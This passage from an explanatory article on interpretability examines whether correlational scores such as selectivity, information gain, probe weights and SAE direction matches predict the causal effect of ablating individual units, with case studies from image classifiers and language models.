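where $\overline{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the units. A negative $\alpha$ discourages selective units and a positive one encourages them. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, they reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 at a cost of about 2%. In a network trained on a harder set of images, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2%. Encouraging selectivity made every network worse.

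The penalty could have moved the selectivity from single units to combinations of them, but the most selective combinations Leavitt and Morcos could find had also become less selective. This is strong evidence that an image classifier can work without class-selective units, but it doesn't show that an ordinary classifier doesn't use the ones it has. Similarly, a river network trained to avoid snow cells might forecast as well as the original, but that wouldn't show whether the original uses its snow cell.

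### The sentiment neuron

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford and colleagues, 2017) reports perhaps the best-known single unit in a language model. Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the text of reviews and found a unit that followed whether a review was positive or negative. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) describes finding such a unit by plotting the values of every hidden unit and looking for one whose values fall into two groups on several sets of labelled reviews. Fixing that unit's output at +1 or −1 then pushes the network to write positive or negative text.

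Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained classifiers to read sentiment from the network's units. Leaving out the sentiment neuron made little difference to a classifier and could improve it. A classifier using 100 random units did better than one using the sentiment neuron.

The comparison with 100 random units rules out that the network stores sentiment only in the sentiment neuron, but that neuron could still be by far the best single unit. Suppose it correlates with sentiment at 0.8, so that it explains 64% of the variance, and 100 other units correlate at only 0.2 each, with independent noise. By the formula for combining weak units, those 100 together explain 81%.

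Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron only from a classifier's inputs, as Luo and colleagues did with their place-like units, so they did not test whether the network can write a positive review without it. The experiment with fixed values is more relevant to that question, but it doesn't show how much the network normally relies on the neuron, which is also true of the experiment on the date unit in Llama-2.

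Donnelly and Roegiest found another problem by testing the network on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to expose errors. The network's final state, which contains the sentiment neuron, was particularly sensitive to the end of the text. The neuron's value in that state could therefore reflect a review's last sentence more than its overall opinion.

Other rankings of units in language models have held up better. Dalvi and colleagues (2019), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained a model to identify the units most relevant to linguistic properties. Leavitt and Morcos report that ablating the selective units did more damage than ablating less selective ones. This is the result expected of a useful ranking, but it doesn't establish what any one unit represents.

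### Information gain against ablation

In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) ranked the same units by both methods in five language models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Each prompt contained a website's domain name and its IP address, and the model had to copy one of them. Kadir and colleagues first ablated whole attention heads and kept the few that mattered more for this task than for three control tasks. They then ranked the "neurons" within these heads, where a neuron is one dimension of a head's output.

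The causal ranking ordered neurons by how much the log-probability of the correct answer's first token fell when each neuron was set to zero. The correlational ranking ordered them by information gain, which here is the mutual information between the neuron's activation (sorted into eight equally filled bins) and the type of prompt (a question about a record or an unrelated sum).

They also used the top neuron from the ablation ranking as a detector of prompts that ask about a record, and tested the detector on an independent set of internet records:

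| Model | Heads kept | Top neurons in the two rankings | Detector's AUC, original source | Detector's AUC, independent source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 | Same neuron | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | Same head, different neuron | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | Different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5 | Same head, different neuron | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2 | Same head, different neuron | 0.969 | 0.463 |

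The rankings agree even less than the table suggests. In Qwen3-8B only one head remained, so the top head had to be the same, and in Gemma-4-E2B there was a 50% chance of a match by luck. The exact match in Qwen3.5-4B is much harder to explain by chance, since the nine heads contain many neurons.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the scores work. Telling a question about a website from a sum is easy, so several neurons may reach the maximum information gain of one bit, which would leave them tied. Information gain also used only the activation at the last token, whereas the ablation removed the neuron at every token. The comparison also covers only the top neuron in each ranking, so the neuron with the largest ablation effect could have come second or third by information gain.

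There was also little reason to expect single neurons to be good detectors, because in the standard attention formula that Kadir and colleagues use, a head's output passes directly into a weight matrix, so its individual dimensions do not form a privileged basis. In Qwen3-8B, the whole head separated the prompts perfectly, but the neuron with the largest ablation effect detected them no better than randomly chosen neurons, whose scores averaged 0.63 when drawn from the same head and 0.73 when drawn from all heads. In the other four models, the neuron with the largest ablation effect clearly beat the random ones.

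Even then, the result depended on the source of the data. In Qwen3.5-4B, the neuron that came first in both rankings was hardly better than guessing on the independent records. In Qwen3.5-9B, the detector had an AUC of 0.285, which means it usually ranked the prompts the wrong way round. Detectors built on whole heads scored at least 0.971 on the same records. Each result comes from a single run per model, so repeating the search could change the pattern for any one model.

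### Hallucination neurons

A 2025 study by Gao and colleagues claimed that a very small set of neurons detects and controls hallucination, in which a language model states something false. Cavus and colleagues, whose probes picked out 22 units across three sets of questions in Gemma 3 4B, proposed five tests for claims of this kind. Three of them examine how the probe chose its units:

| Test | Sign of trouble | Trivia | Biomedical | Web search |
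|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of selected units that correlate above 0.7 with an unselected one | Above about 30% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Average overlap between selections from resampled data | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Share of selected units that also lead the ranking of a probe that spreads its weight | Below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

The selections failed all three tests on every set of questions. Overlap is intersection over union. The probe in the last row uses a penalty on squared weights. It disagrees with the sparse probe, which is another sign that the sparse probe was selecting among near-duplicates.

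Another test compares the units selected for different data sets and models. The selections for the three sets of questions had few units in common, but the probes transferred quite well. The probe for web-search questions detected false biomedical answers with an AUC of 0.809, using none of the units selected for biomedical questions. The information is therefore available from different sets of units.

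The remaining test measured accuracy after setting selected units to zero. On trivia questions, zeroing nine units lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. On biomedical questions, zeroing seven units in MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, lowered accuracy from 48.6% to 47.7%. Both changes were statistically significant. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected units have an effect that random units from the same layers do not reproduce.

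The figures for the random units support this only weakly. They appear to be accuracies after the same intervention, 48.2% for trivia and 50.4% for biomedical questions. If so, altering random units lowered trivia accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the selected units. It raised biomedical accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the change the selected units produced. The significance test compared the altered model with the unaltered one, so it does not show that the selected units matter more than random ones. Doubling the selected units' activations also lowered accuracy in both models, which would be surprising if these units simply turned truthfulness up or down.

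The most informative control would be to ablate the near-duplicate units that the probe left out, which Cavus and colleagues propose for future work. If this had as much effect as ablating the selected units, the particular units selected would hardly matter. Cavus and colleagues also did not test whether the intervention damaged the model's general abilities, and a slightly damaged model would answer fewer questions correctly whatever the units represent.

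### Correlating contributions instead of activations

Correlation can be a better guide when researchers apply it to a unit's effect instead of its activity. A simple estimate of unit $j$'s contribution to an output $y$ is

$$
c_j=h_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j},
$$

its activation multiplied by the sensitivity of the output. In a linear network this is exactly how much the output would fall if someone set the unit to zero. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* mostly uses a version based on integrated gradients, the method that Kratzert and colleagues applied to the snow cell.

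The study calculated the contributions of the channels in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on 50,000 images. A channel is one detector applied at every position in the image. The researchers trained SAEs to find groups of channels that contribute together. For each class, they chose the group that correlated best with it and ablated that group's leading channels. They then repeated the procedure with groups based on activations instead of contributions.

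Ablating fewer channels was enough to disrupt recognition of the target class when the channels came from the contribution groups. Removing about 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on the black widow spider class and left other classes mostly unaffected.

ViT-B, an image classifier built as a transformer, shows more clearly how activations can mislead. Activation groups correlated more strongly with image classes than contribution groups did, and their correlation rose with depth. Yet in the deeper half of the network's main stream of activations, ablating an activation group hurt a randomly chosen other class more than the target class. The exact effect sizes are uncertain because each layer was tested in only six trials, each with ten target classes and ten images per class.

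The researchers suggest that some channels carry information about a class but lower its score. Suppose a unit is active only on pictures of pandas and has a weight of −1 in the calculation of the panda score. It correlates perfectly with the class, but setting it to zero raises the panda score. Its contribution is negative, so a researcher who ranked units by contribution would not mistake it for one that raises the score.

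The comparison favoured contributions to some extent. The SAEs for contributions received only the positive ones, so their groups couldn't include channels that were acting as suppressors, whereas the activation groups could. Contributions also contain the gradient, which approximates the effect of an ablation, so we would expect them to predict that effect better than activity does. Still, ranking channels by contribution requires no ablations, and it found channels whose removal had the intended effect more reliably than ranking them by activation did.

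### Planted features

Nobody knows the correct list of features in a real network, so Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a small network with known ones. It squeezes 32 artificial features into 8 hidden units and keeps 22 of them, each as a direction in the hidden layer. Bal trained SAEs on the activations and matched each planted feature with the most similar SAE direction. Bal used the usual measure, cosine similarity, but ignored its sign, so identical and opposite directions both scored 1 and directions at right angles scored 0. A score of at least 0.90 counted as a match.

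To test a match, Bal switched on one planted feature, set the matching SAE direction to zero and measured the output. Specificity is the fall in that feature's output divided by the average change in the outputs of all the others. Pooled across a good SAE and a deliberately degraded one, match quality had a correlation of 0.657 with the logarithm of specificity.

In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matched directions (77%) never became active when their feature was present, so ablating them did nothing. The paper's abstract describes all 17 as passing the 0.90 similarity threshold, but only one did, at 0.92. The good SAE is a more serious warning, because two of its 22 matched directions never became active despite similarities above 0.9999.

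Bal repeated the experiment with a more reproducible training procedure and traced the near-perfect failures to pairs of planted features that point in opposite directions. The SAE had learned a single direction for each pair. This direction matched both features almost perfectly, but because SAE activations can't be negative, it was active for only one of them. Forcing it to a negative value still raised the other feature's output, with a specificity of 310 in one case, so a researcher could use the direction to steer that feature but not to detect it.

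In the repeated experiment, counting only directions that became active, match quality correlated with specificity at 0.859 in the good SAE (21 pairs) and 0.471 in the degraded one (18 pairs). If the pairs are independent, the rough 95% intervals are 0.68 to 0.94 and 0.01 to 0.77, so match quality might be almost useless for predicting specificity in a poor SAE. Bal also tried 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2. Only seven passed a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those never became active.

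A search that correlates activations with the target would have avoided this mistake, because a unit whose activation is always zero has no variation to correlate. Matching directions doesn't test whether the unit activates. Running the SAE on inputs that contain the feature would have caught every matched unit that stayed at zero, and it takes very little compute. Similarly, running a search on random networks, as Heap and colleagues did for SAEs, identifies features that appear without training.

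### How much a ranking helps

The correlation between a unit's score and its effect determines how good a shortlist the score produces. Suppose a researcher wants to find the 20 most influential of 1,000 units. If scores and effects jointly follow a normal distribution, the expected number of these units on the shortlist is:

| Correlation between score and effect | Found in the top 20 | Found in the top 100 | Where a correlation of about this size appeared |
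|---|---|---|---|
| −0.43 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Selectivity and overall damage in CIFAR-10 networks |
| 0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | The same networks, later layers only |
| 0.22 | 1.2 | 4.4 | Selectivity and damage to the worst-affected class |
| 0.47 | 3.0 | 8.7 | Match and specificity in a degraded SAE |
| 0.66 | 5.5 | 13.0 | Match and specificity in two SAEs together |
| 0.86 | 10.1 | 18.4 | Match and specificity in a good SAE |

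At 0.66, the top tenth of the ranking is a fair shortlist, since it contains about two-thirds of the units that matter. The top 20 would still miss most of them, and the single highest-scoring unit might not be one of them. At 0.22, the top 100 contains about twice as many as a random list of 100 would, which is useful if ablations take little compute. At zero, the ranking is no better than a random list, and at −0.43 it is much worse, because it tends to place the units that matter near the bottom.

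Real effects often have longer tails than a normal distribution. If one or two units account for most of the effect, finding them matters more than the total. Under the same assumptions, a list of 100 includes the most influential unit about 86% of the time at a correlation of 0.66, but about 28% of the time at 0.22.

Before trusting a ranking of units in a particular network, a researcher can ablate a random sample from the whole layer, including low-scoring units, and estimate how well the scores correlate with the damage. The damage should be measured on the relevant outcome, such as accuracy on pandas or the forecast of the spring melt. With 50 independent units, chance correlations rarely exceed about 0.28, so the sample would usually be enough to detect a correlation of 0.66 but could easily miss one of 0.22. Ablating groups of similar units together also helps, because near-duplicates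 and self-repair can hide the damage. The sample can also show that the score measures the wrong thing, as selectivity for speckle did in the radar network.
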